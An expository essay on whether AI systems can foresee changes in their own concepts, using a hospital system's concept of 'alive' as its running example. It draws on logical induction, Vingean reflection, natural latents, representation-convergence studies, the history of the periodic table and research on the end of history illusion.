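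Later researchers disagree about how often a correct public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct forecast, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reaches the more optimistic conclusion that accurate and efficient prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect the outcome. It draws on outcome indistinguishability, which roughly means that a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones. A forecaster could pass such tests over thousands of patients without knowing what would happen to any one of them.

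The system also needs to know how the developer will react. It could find out by announcing a forecast, observing the credence that results, and announcing that credence next time. In the example above, this halves the error each time. If the developer reacted more strongly, so that the later credence was 1.25 − 1.5p (but never below 0 or above 1), a first forecast of 0.6 would lead to 0.35, then about 0.73, then 0.16. After that, the results would alternate between 1 and 0 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would have come true.

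A forecast can also come true because the developer trusts the system enough to train it to match whatever it forecasts. Every forecast would then be correct, and the hospital might be impressed by the system's perfect record without realising that the system was choosing its own concept of death.

### Popper's calculating machine

Karl Popper gave another argument against self-prediction in a 1950 paper on physics, separate from his argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He imagined a calculating machine that obeys classical physics and knows all its laws, and asked whether it could predict its own future states. In outline, the difficulty is this:

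1. To predict its later state, the machine needs a full description of its present state.
2. Storing that description changes its state, so the description is already out of date.
3. If it corrects the description, it changes its state again.
4. Even with a perfect description, it would still have to calculate the result. To predict the answer to its own next calculation, it has to do that calculation, so it gets the answer no sooner than it would have anyway.

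A system trying to model its own later self is a little like the narrator of Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy*, who spends a year writing the story of his life and has only reached his first day.

Developers can get round the second and third steps by saving a copy of a system's weights. The copy remains an accurate description of the system at that moment, whatever happens to the system afterwards. Someone who also has the training data and the random choices made during training can, in principle, calculate what the training will produce.

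The fourth step is harder to avoid because it concerns time. A faster computer could finish the calculation before the system finished its training, but then a different machine would be making the prediction. Popper extended his argument to groups of machines that exchange their results, since the group can't predict its own results before it produces them either. The hospital, however, only wants to foresee what one system will do, so it doesn't matter if the computer making the prediction can't predict itself.

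### The cost of predicting a learning process

Some long calculations have shortcuts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of deciding whether a long sum of ones, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, is even. Someone who notices that the answer depends only on the number of ones could program a computer to answer thousands of such questions. It is much less obvious how to find the 87,653rd digit of π without a long calculation. People can know exactly how to calculate that digit and still be unsure whether it is odd or even. Thinking can reduce this kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, but it can't reduce uncertainty about how a hidden coin landed.

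Much of the uncertainty about a planned training run is logical. The developer has the starting weights, the data and the rule for adjusting the weights, so finding the result is mostly arithmetic. But there is a lot of arithmetic, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. To predict the final weights exactly, a forecaster may have to carry out every adjustment in order, which is the same work as training the system.

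A diagonal argument shows that no shortcut for predicting a program's output works for every program. Suppose a method could always tell, in far fewer than n steps, what a program would output after n steps. A programmer could then write a program that uses the method to predict its own output and then outputs the opposite of the prediction. This program would finish within n steps, and the method would be wrong about it. So some programs take roughly as long to predict as to run.

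Some processes can't be forecast, but it doesn't follow that training a hospital AI system is one of them. Nobody designs training to make forecasts fail, and it is hard to be sure that a calculation has no shortcut. In the 1990s, for example, mathematicians found a formula that gives any base-16 digit of π without calculating the earlier ones.

The hospital doesn't need the exact weights. Someone who can't calculate a distant digit of π can still say that it has about a 10% chance of being a 7. Similarly, a developer who had trained fifty systems on doctors' decisions, and found that forty of them came to call fewer patients alive, could make a reasonable forecast about the fifty-first without a long calculation. The argument that forecasting takes too much computation is strongest against exact forecasts about unusual patients, where past training runs help least.

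### Trusting a later belief without working it out

A reasoner that lacks the computing time for a calculation today may have it next month. Garrabrant and colleagues worked out how such a reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical claims in the meantime, including claims about the probabilities it will assign later.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each mathematical claim as a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the reasoner's credence as the ticket's price. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Each day it uses Brouwer's theorem to find prices that leave the traders almost nothing to gain, even after they react to those prices.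 Their reactions have to be continuous, as in the economists' argument.

Write Pₙ(φₙ) for the reasoner's credence on day n in a claim φₙ, and Eₙ for what it expects on day n. If f(n) is some later day, a logical inductor satisfies:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

The sign ≈ means that the difference shrinks towards zero as n grows. The reasoner therefore learns to have the same credence today as it expects to have later, much like an agent that obeys Reflection. A further theorem implies that if the reasoner supposes it will one day be more than 95% sure of a conjecture, on that supposition it should be at least about 95% sure now, even if it has no idea what the proof will be.

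A logical inductor can also handle a claim like "At ten tomorrow, my credence in this claim will be below 80%." The claim would be false if the inductor were confident in it then, and true if the inductor were confident in its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credences in a series of such claims approach 80%, until no fast trader can tell whether they are just above or just below. The inductor also does not completely trust its later self about such claims.

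These results hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The results also don't cover new concepts, because every price is the price of a sentence in a formal language that Garrabrant and colleagues choose in advance. The reasoner can consider more of these sentences over time, but it can't add one that the language can't express.

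However, the language can be rich enough to describe any computer program. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the claim that the program produced by a certain training run will output "dead" when given a certain patient's file. This would be a fourth-level forecast, and the inductor could make it without understanding why the program would give that output.

The language therefore already contains every concept a computer could ever use, because it contains a description of every program that could sort patients. But the reasoner still has to work out which of those programs is the future concept of "alive", just as it would have to find the right combination in a list of all the combinations in Fodor's theory.

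### Reasoning about a successor in general terms

People rarely predict their own behaviour in detail. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city but trusts their later self to work out their individual steps on arrival.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge), apply this idea to AI systems that improve themselves. If a system could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, they argue, it would already be as smart as the successor. MacIntyre's argument is similar but concerns concepts rather than intelligence, and Fallenstein and Soares draw a different conclusion, that the system should reason about its successor more abstractly. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov.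 Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched for moves.

In the formal versions, a system proves general statements about its successor, such as "every action it takes will be one that it has proved to be safe". Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly proposes requiring a proof for every change a self-modifying program makes, so that people can prove things about the program even though it keeps changing.

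A system that relies on its successor's proofs has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true, which causes trouble if the two use the same rules of proof. Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that a reasoner that can prove "if I can prove this claim, it is true" can already prove the claim itself. A reasoner that could prove this about every claim could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Demski and Garrabrant also describe the opposite danger, in which an agent that trusts its later self without a reason may put a task off forever because it can always do it later. Researchers have avoided both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that looks for a good enough option.

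General guarantees like these help a system that will become smarter, but they help less if its concepts will change. Suppose the hospital system proves that its successor will act only after proving that the action will keep every patient alive. If the successor's concept of "alive" requires brain function, its proofs won't cover the ventilated patient, and it can give her ventilator to somebody else without breaking the guarantee. The hospital could require the successor to use the old concept in its proofs, but then the successor would have to keep her on the ventilator even if the new concept was better.

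Demski and Garrabrant point out that people's values survive radical changes in physical theory, because people value things like friends and houses rather than particles. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to know what happens to values when these everyday categories, which include "alive," change.

### Training a copy

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by testing the training on a copy first. She copies the system's weights, trains the copy on the planned data, and gives the same patient files to both systems. If their verdicts differ on five files in a thousand, she has a third-level forecast of how much the original's verdicts will change. The five files themselves give her a fourth-level forecast.

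The changed copy gives the developer a forecast of how training would change the original. The original still sorts patients as it did before, and the hospital can decide not to train it. No patient's ventilator depends on the copy. Whether this counts as forecasting is open to question, because the developer observes the copy's new concept after the change rather than predicting it. MacIntyre could accept the procedure, since something had to acquire the concept before anyone could say what it was.

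The system can report this forecast if the developer shows it the results, but it doesn't make the forecast by examining itself. In the same way, a woman might expect to go grey at forty because her identical twin did. Where the forecast comes from matters little to a hospital that only wants to know whether to rely on a goal report, but it matters a good deal when asking what a system can foresee alone.

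The original may not turn out like the copy. The order of the training examples is often random, so two systems that start out identical could finish with different concepts. The developer can try to repeat the same random choices, or she can train several copies. If seven out of ten copies call the ventilated patient dead, 0.7 is a sensible estimate of the probability that the original will too, though she has to pay for ten training runs to get it.

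A full trial costs as much as the training it is meant to forecast. If the hospital likes the result, however, it can use the trained copy and leave the original untrained. It then pays for the training only once, and has had the chance to reject the result. A developer could get a cheaper forecast by training a smaller model or using a tenth of the data, but she would need some reason to think that concepts change in the same way at the smaller scale.

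Announced forecasts are a problem here too. If the developer sees the copy's results and changes the training data, the trial no longer shows what will happen to the original. In the earlier example, the later credence depends linearly on the forecast, so two trials would be enough to find the fixed point. She would prepare the data as if the forecast were 0 in the first trial and 1 in the second, which would lead to credences of 0.8 and 0.3. On the line through these two results, the forecast equals the later credence at about 0.53. A more complicated reaction would take more trials.

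A trial can't include data that nobody has yet. If a developer in 1950 had trained a copy on every hospital record then available, the copy would probably have gone on calling the same patients alive, because hardly any of those records could have included a patient like the ventilated one. Ismael makes a similar point about physics, that however much a predictor inside the world knows about the past, it can't be sure it has found everything that might affect what happens next.

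The developer could invent records of ventilated patients, but she would have to think of such patients first. She would also have to mark each one as alive or dead, which is what she wanted to learn from the trial. Training a copy is therefore a good way to forecast the effects of data the developer already has, but not what a system will learn from events that haven't happened.

### Describing the copy's concept to the original

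Suppose the trial works, and the copy has learned to sort patients by brain function. The original still has only its three signs of life. A hundred patients are the same on all three, with a beating heart, a chest that moves with the ventilator, and no response to anything. The copy classifies 60 of them as alive and 40 as dead, using brain recordings that the original has never learned to read.

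The original can't tell these patients apart, so its best forecast is that each has a 40% chance of being reclassified from alive to dead. If it has to predict a verdict for each, it should predict "alive" every time. It will be right about 60 of them, and no rule based on the three signs would do better.

This failure is useful evidence. If several copies, trained separately, divide the hundred patients the same way, they are probably using a real distinction that the original doesn't make. The original could then tell the hospital, "I will come to treat some unresponsive patients on ventilators differently from others, and I can't yet tell which." That is more specific than most second-level forecasts, and the original can make it without the concept of brain function.

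The copy also makes De Blanc's method of translation possible, because it supplies the new ontology that the search for φ requires. The method would show how the original's goal applies to the copy's categories. For example, it would probably translate a patient with a heartbeat but no brain function as "alive". But the translation wouldn't teach the original what brain function is.

The copy could try to explain its concept in words, but as with the child and density, this will work only if the original has something to build the concept from. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar problem for an AI system trying to help a toddler, whose ideas about the world may not make enough sense for the system to act on. If the original asked the copy, "Do you still keep every patient alive?", the copy's answer would depend on whether the question used the original's concept of "alive" or the copy's.

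The copy's explanation could also be wrong, since a system can sort patients reliably without being able to say how. To test the explanation, the hospital could give it to a neurologist who doesn't know the verdicts and ask her to apply it to the same hundred patients. If she divides them into the same groups of 60 and 40, it is probably a good description of how the copy sorts them.

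## Whether later concepts can be worked out from earlier knowledge

A developer who trains a copy of a system can forecast how her existing data will change its concepts, but not how later discoveries will. Whether anyone can foresee those later changes depends partly on why people replace one concept with another. If some ways of sorting things are much more useful than others because of how the world is, learners should tend to arrive at the same concepts, and a system might roughly predict how its own will change. If concepts depend mostly on convenience, or on what somebody happens to think of, a concept that has been stable for decades could still change next year for a reason the system could not have considered.

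The periodic table gives some support to both views.

### Filling a gap and replacing a scheme

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight (how heavy their atoms are relative to one another). Elements that behave alike appeared at regular intervals, so he grouped them together. To keep the groups consistent he had to leave some places empty, and he claimed that undiscovered elements belonged there.

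In 1871 Mendeleev described an undiscovered element that would fill the empty place between silicon and tin in his periodic table. He called it eka-silicon and could estimate its properties from its neighbours. Silicon has an atomic weight of 28 and tin 118. On either side were arsenic, at 75, and another undiscovered element, which he put at 68. The average of the four weights is 72.25, and he predicted 72. Clemens Winkler discovered the element in 1886 and named it germanium.

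| | Mendeleev's prediction | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.63 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.33 |
| Melting point | high | 938 °C |
| Boiling point of its chloride | below 100 °C | about 86 °C |
| Density of its chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.88 |

This was a very good content forecast. Mendeleev had described the new kind of thing in enough detail for a chemist to recognise it. He did less well with argon, which was discovered in the 1890s. His table had no group for it, and he suspected it was a form of nitrogen.

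Mendeleev also had trouble placing tellurium and iodine. Iodine behaves like chlorine and bromine, so it has to come after tellurium in the table, but tellurium has the higher atomic weight (127.6 against 126.9). He put them in the order their chemistry required and wrongly assumed that chemists had mismeasured tellurium's atomic weight.

In 1913 the physicist Henry Moseley measured the X-rays that elements give off when electrons strike them. Write ν for the frequency of a particular X-ray and Z for the element's place in the table. He found that, to a good approximation:

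√ν = k × (Z − 1)

The number k is the same for every element, so each step along the table raises √ν by the same amount, however much the atomic weight changes. Tellurium is number 52 and iodine is number 53, the order that fits their chemistry. Physicists came to understand Z, the atomic number, as the amount of positive charge in the nucleus, and in 1923 an international committee of chemists adopted it as the property that identifies an element.

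This changed how chemists sorted samples. Lead from uranium ores has an atomic weight of about 206, while ordinary lead has one of about 207. They are two elements if atomic weight defines an element, but one if atomic number does. The facts about the samples are the same either way, so this counts as a conceptual revision by the rough test used for death. Even if, as one could argue, chemists had been talking about nuclear charge all along without knowing it, that wouldn't have helped Mendeleev forecast the change.

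The numbers were already available, since John Newlands had numbered the elements in order in the 1860s. But nobody yet knew that an element's place in the list measured anything in the atom, so Newlands was in much the same position as Carey's two-year-olds with their number words.

Mendeleev could predict germanium because his scheme already had a place for it and determined most of its properties. He could not have used the scheme to predict that chemists would stop defining elements by weight, because all his predictions started from weight. The hospital system fills gaps in the same way when it lists the combinations of signs missing from its records. Defining life by brain function would replace the system's scheme, and that change could not be predicted from the list.

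A classification scheme that has correctly predicted missing cases can also seem less likely to be revised than it is. The discovery of germanium in 1886 must have seemed like excellent evidence that atomic weight was the right basis for the periodic table, but 27 years later Moseley's measurements showed that the right basis was atomic number. An AI system that had correctly predicted hundreds of new kinds of patient would have good reason to trust its categories for the next ordinary patient, but much less reason to think that the meaning of "alive" would never change.

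### Theories that nobody considered

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that scientists are usually in Mendeleev's position. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists usually choose a theory by eliminating the rivals they can think of.
2. In the past, they repeatedly failed to think of rivals that the evidence of the day supported about equally well.
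3. Later scientists thought of those rivals and accepted them.
4. So today's scientists are probably failing to think of theories that their successors will accept.

According to Buonocore, Margoni and Pero's *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (2023), Stanford thinks current scientists are very unlikely to have exhausted the plausible alternatives to their theories when all their predecessors failed to. A passage quoted in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) connects this view to concepts, since Stanford expects future scientists to regard some of the missing alternatives as "absolutely fundamental", or as necessary for even understanding the theories that follow them.

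*Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* points out that Stanford took his main cases from biology, whereas philosophers had mostly argued about physics. One case is Darwin's theory that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring, so a child has her father's nose because his nose helped to produce hers. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton looked for the particles by transfusing blood between rabbits and found no effect on their young. He came to think that the father's nose and the child's both grew from material passed down the family line, with neither causing the other. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered this kind of explanation and that he had trouble following it when Galton put it to him.

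Darwin already had the concepts he needed. He had explained the likeness between species by their common ancestry, so he knew that two things can resemble each other because of a shared cause. Some of Stanford's evidence is therefore about people failing to combine ideas they already had, which is a different problem from lacking a concept that no combination would supply. A machine that searched through combinations more thoroughly than Darwin might do better at the first problem without making progress on the second. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes Stanford blaming human "cognitive constitutions or faculties" for the failures, and an AI system's faculties may have different weaknesses.

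Stanford's critics have questioned how much he added to earlier arguments. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes the argument as a combination of two older ones, that the evidence never singles out one theory and that many successful theories of the past were false. According to Buonocore and colleagues, Juha Saatsi doesn't think Stanford's induction is very new either. For a forecaster, the argument's novelty matters less than whether the historical record supports its conclusion. Science has far more people and far better instruments than it had in Darwin's day, so Darwin's failures may be weak evidence about the next fifty years.

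The main reply is that a lot survives when theories change. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. For light striking glass head-on, his result is:

R = ((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²

Here n₁ and n₂ measure how much air and glass slow light. They are about 1 and 1.5, so R is (0.5 / 2.5)² = 0.04, and the front surface of a pane reflects about 4% of the light. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic substance filling all space. Maxwell's theory, which physicists accept today, treats light as a wave in the electromagnetic field and gives the same formula. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall used this case to argue that scientists keep the mathematical structure of their best theories even when they change their minds about what the world contains. The periodic table fits this too, since chemists kept nearly all of Mendeleev's order but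 now base it on atomic number instead of atomic weight.

This is encouraging, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. Stanford replies that people can identify the lasting parts of a theory only with hindsight. Maxwell wrote that there could be no doubt about the ether, which physicists later abandoned. Mendeleev would surely have named atomic weight as the most secure thing in his table, but atomic number later replaced it as the basis for ordering the elements. To forecast which of its concepts will last, a system would need a test that it could apply before the change, and Stanford saw no prospect of finding one.

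### A test for concepts that will translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers a test for when a scientist can be sure that a concept she uses now will still be expressible in a theory nobody has thought of yet.

Their result concerns latent variables, which an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The temperature of a gas is a good example. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with his own, Λ_B. The conditions are:

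- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** once you know the value of an agent's latent variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. This has to hold for both Λ_A and Λ_B.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ_A from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If all three hold, Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of Alice's. Intuitively, mediation means that whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. Alice's variable is something they have in common, because you can read it off either of them, so Bob's variable must contain it.

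Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can't get this guarantee any other way. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, learning it again gives no further information about X₂. He could also use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob picks, it must therefore be a function of each observation separately, which is redundancy. They call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

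The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, examining one chunk gives you no further information about a distant one. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For instance, a mother's height and her daughter's are related, but you can't use either height alone to work out the exact value of a quantity that accounts for the relation.

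The theorem still gives a guarantee when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then tosses it 1,000 more times. Before she starts, she considers every degree of bias equally likely. The two batches will nearly always have the same majority, unless the coin is almost fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

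In the hospital, let X₁ be whether a patient's heart is beating and X₂ whether she breathes unaided. In records from before ventilators, the living do both and the dead do neither. Anyone can therefore tell from either sign alone whether a patient is alive, which makes "alive" an exact natural latent. Any successor that makes the same predictions about these records, and can explain why the two signs go together, must have a concept from which it can recover "alive". So the system has reason, before the change, to expect that its concept will translate into the successor's.

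The result has two limitations that matter for forecasting, though. A successor that knows about ventilators doesn't make the same predictions, because it expects some patients to have a heartbeat without breathing for themselves. The agreement condition then fails, and with it the guarantee. Also, the guarantee says that Bob can express Alice's concept, not that Alice can express his. It would help a successor to interpret the old system's goal, as de Blanc's maps do, but it wouldn't tell the old system what its successor's concepts will be. (If both agents use natural latents for the same observations, each can express the other's.)

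Even if both systems know about ventilators, the guarantee can miss the patients who matter most. Take 1,000 patients, with invented numbers:

| Patients | Heartbeat | Breathes unaided | Old concept | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | yes | yes | alive | alive |
| 15 | no | no | dead | dead |
| 5 | yes | no | alive | dead |

The old concept classifies patients by heartbeat and the new one by brain function, which in this example coincides with unaided breathing. Both satisfy mediation. The old concept is also still nearly redundant, because knowing whether a patient breathes unaided leaves the old classification uncertain only for the 20 patients who don't, 5 of whom have a heartbeat. The uncertainty is 0.81 bits for each of these 20, but only 0.016 bits when averaged over all 1,000 patients. The theorem therefore limits the error in translating the old concept into the new one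 to about 0.03 bits. The two concepts agree on 995 patients, but the hospital's decision about the ventilators depends on the other five.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but don't prove, that many different minds will tend to arrive at natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that still explain what the observations share. Researchers can test whether separately trained systems end up with similar concepts.

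### Whether different models learn the same concepts

A neural network turns each item it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and two items are near each other if their representations are similar. To compare two networks, researchers can give both the same thousand items, find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network, and calculate the average fraction of neighbours that the networks share. This score is 1 if the neighbours always match and close to 0 if they match only by chance.

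*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The researchers compared 78 vision models and found that those able to do more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models. Their explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so systems that can do more have fewer ways to differ.

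If this is right, a system could expect its concepts to move towards those of more capable systems, and could study those systems to see how its own concepts might change. Huh and colleagues found that the agreement between pictures and captions rose only to 0.16, and they left open whether that was a strong result. They also pointed out that people often build AI systems to reason as humans do, which could make the systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

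Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity scores rise because larger networks use longer lists of numbers to represent each input. When researchers report the best match between any two layers, deeper networks also have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and counted only the agreement above what the shuffled pairs produced.

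After the correction, most of the trend in measures of overall layout disappeared. For one widely used measure, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the neighbours still match in a bigger collection. Among 1,024 items, there may be only one other car near a photograph of a car, so it is the nearest item for both networks. Among millions, the nearest item may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap held steady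 when the comparison used the nearest one per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that pictures and text lead models to the same broad categories but different fine distinctions.

Researchers still dispute the evidence for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that networks were more alike before training (0.864) than after it (0.612), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from their shared design. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the critics have been testing claims of different strength. Matching the ten nearest items is a harder test in a larger collection, because those items are much closer together.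 They also show that the correction for chance matches can itself remove a trend, and conclude that convergence in overall layout is still an open question.

Koepke and colleagues report in passing that models agree much better when they learn from the same kind of data. Six language models from different families ordered the captions within a single category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This may be the most useful finding for the hospital, because a language model's successor will probably be another language model. If a system's distinctions already match those of several others, it has some reason to predict that a successor trained on similar text will make them too.

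That reason is weakest where the hospital needs it most. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two networks can agree on one set of inputs and differ on others, so any claim of convergence holds only for the inputs that researchers compared. Several systems trained on the hospital's records from before ventilators could agree about every patient in them and then disagree about the first patient on a ventilator. They might also agree about her just before their concepts all change together. Models built in the same few years learn from much the same text, so agreement among them is not a sign that a concept has stopped changing, just as agreement among chemists in 1890 was not.

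Similar representations also don't guarantee similar verdicts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers should look at how a system uses its representations to perform a task, because a resemblance between two networks might be a coincidence. Two systems could place the ventilated patient near the same other patients, yet one could classify her as alive and the other as dead.

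### Forecasting which ideas researchers will combine

Another way to look for later concepts is to predict what researchers will study next. Mario Krenn and colleagues set up a competition to do this for artificial intelligence, described in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022). They extracted a list of concepts from scientific papers and linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper. Competitors had to predict which unlinked pairs would be linked a few years later. *FOS* (2025), a more recent benchmark of the same kind, reports that the network had about 64,000 concepts, which makes about two billion possible pairs.

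Programs can work out later concepts from earlier knowledge surprisingly well. *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (2026) reports that 72% of the links its program ranked highest appeared within 24 months, about 41 times the 1.75% rate for all candidate links. Some of those links may have been obvious to any engineer, so the researchers also ran a stricter test, using only pairs that no earlier paper had mentioned together under any variant of their names.

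All of these forecasts are of new pairings between concepts already on the list, and a program that ranks those pairs can't produce a concept that isn't on it. A similar program given the medical journals in 1950 might well have predicted that doctors would soon write about coma and artificial respiration in the same papers. It couldn't have ranked "brain death", because no paper contained the term. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) extends the method to predict how often papers on a new pairing will be cited, but it mentions forecasting new concepts only as something that might become possible.

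A pairing can still be a good clue. Some new concepts combine old ones, and others may arise when researchers start studying two things together and find that neither concept quite fits. *FOS* describes a method by Salatino and colleagues that models how research areas are related over time and picks out emerging topics before researchers have formally recognised them. A forecast like that would identify which part of medicine to watch but not what the new concept will be, so it belongs at the second of the five levels. In 1950, advice to watch research on coma and artificial respiration would have been useful to a hospital.

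These programs also forecast what people will write about, and researchers may write about a pairing because it is fashionable or funded. Practical pressures shaped the Harvard committee's definition of death too, so a program that detected such pressures might forecast some revisions better than one that used only the facts about patients.

### Models that have read nothing recent

The most direct test would be to see whether a learner with only earlier knowledge can reach a later concept. People can't be made to forget what they know, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a language model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone.

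*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest such models, talkie, which has 13 billion weights. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave it short descriptions of historical events and measured its surprise, meaning how low a probability it gave to the words. They report that surprise rises for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off (quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*).

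*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar result for several historical models. Across 2,344 events, the text becomes harder for each model to predict from around its own cutoff date. The researchers also asked the models about the events directly, since a model that can correctly answer questions about what happened after its cutoff has probably been trained on modern text by mistake.

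These results suggest that the models lack knowledge of later events, which any test of foresight requires. They are much weaker evidence about concepts, because the measure doesn't distinguish new details, as in a description of a coronation in 1953, from a word the model has never seen, such as "transistor". Surprise might also be high for the exact wording of an idea that the model could have reached by itself.

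Levine and colleagues propose a harder test as a research question. The programmer Simon Willison quotes them repeating a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. They also ask whether such models can be taught to program. Success would show only that a model can acquire a later concept when somebody explains it, as the hospital system could from a neurologist.

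If a model passed Hassabis's test, that would be strong evidence that later concepts can be worked out from earlier knowledge. Einstein took at least four years to get from the physics of 1911 to general relativity. But by 1911 he had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so a model with that cutoff would start with some of the hardest work done. A 1900 cutoff would make the test harder. With either cutoff, the model would have discovered the theory, and MacIntyre could say that it could describe the theory because it had discovered it. To forecast the change in physics, the model would also have to judge that physicists would accept this theory over all the others it could write down.

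Failure would be harder to interpret, because the models aren't very capable yet. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that talkie did poorly when it had to write its own answers, and that even the version trained to follow instructions struggled to fill in missing passages. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reported that GPT-1914, an earlier model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, contained no later ideas but wrote less fluently and cogently than real writers of the period. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed to come up with general relativity, and a model like this may fail simply because it reasons badly.

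The wording of a question can also reveal the concept the model is supposed to work out. For example, asking a model whose knowledge ends in 1911 whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time gives it the idea. A fair test would use only the vocabulary and puzzles of the period. It would also count all the other theories the model proposed with equal confidence, since one of ten thousand ideas may be right by luck.

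A simpler test would suit the hospital case better. Researchers could describe the ventilated patient to talkie in the language of 1930 and ask whether she is alive, then ask what doctors and judges would say once machines had made such patients common. The second answer would be a fourth-level forecast, and the researchers already know what it should be. They would have to word the description carefully, because mentioning that her brain has stopped working would hint at which organ matters.

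## How well people and language models foresee their own changes

Even a system that could work out its later concepts from what it knows now would have no reason to try unless it expected to change. People often expect to be much the same in ten years, though they can usually say how they have changed over the last ten.

### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through a television show's website. In their largest study, 7,519 people filled in a short questionnaire measuring five personality traits, including conscientiousness and openness to experience. Some of them, chosen at random, then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier. The rest filled it in as they thought they would ten years later.

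For each person, the researchers took the gap between the two sets of answers, ignoring whether a trait had gone up or down. They then compared the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered, and did the same at every other age. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered, and the difference was about as large in later life as in early adulthood. Studies of values and preferences gave similar results:

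| | People | Predictors compared with reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Personality: five traits | 7,519 | −0.14 |
| Values: the importance of ten, such as success and security | 2,717 | −0.46 |
| Preferences: favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and best friend | 7,130 | −0.19 |

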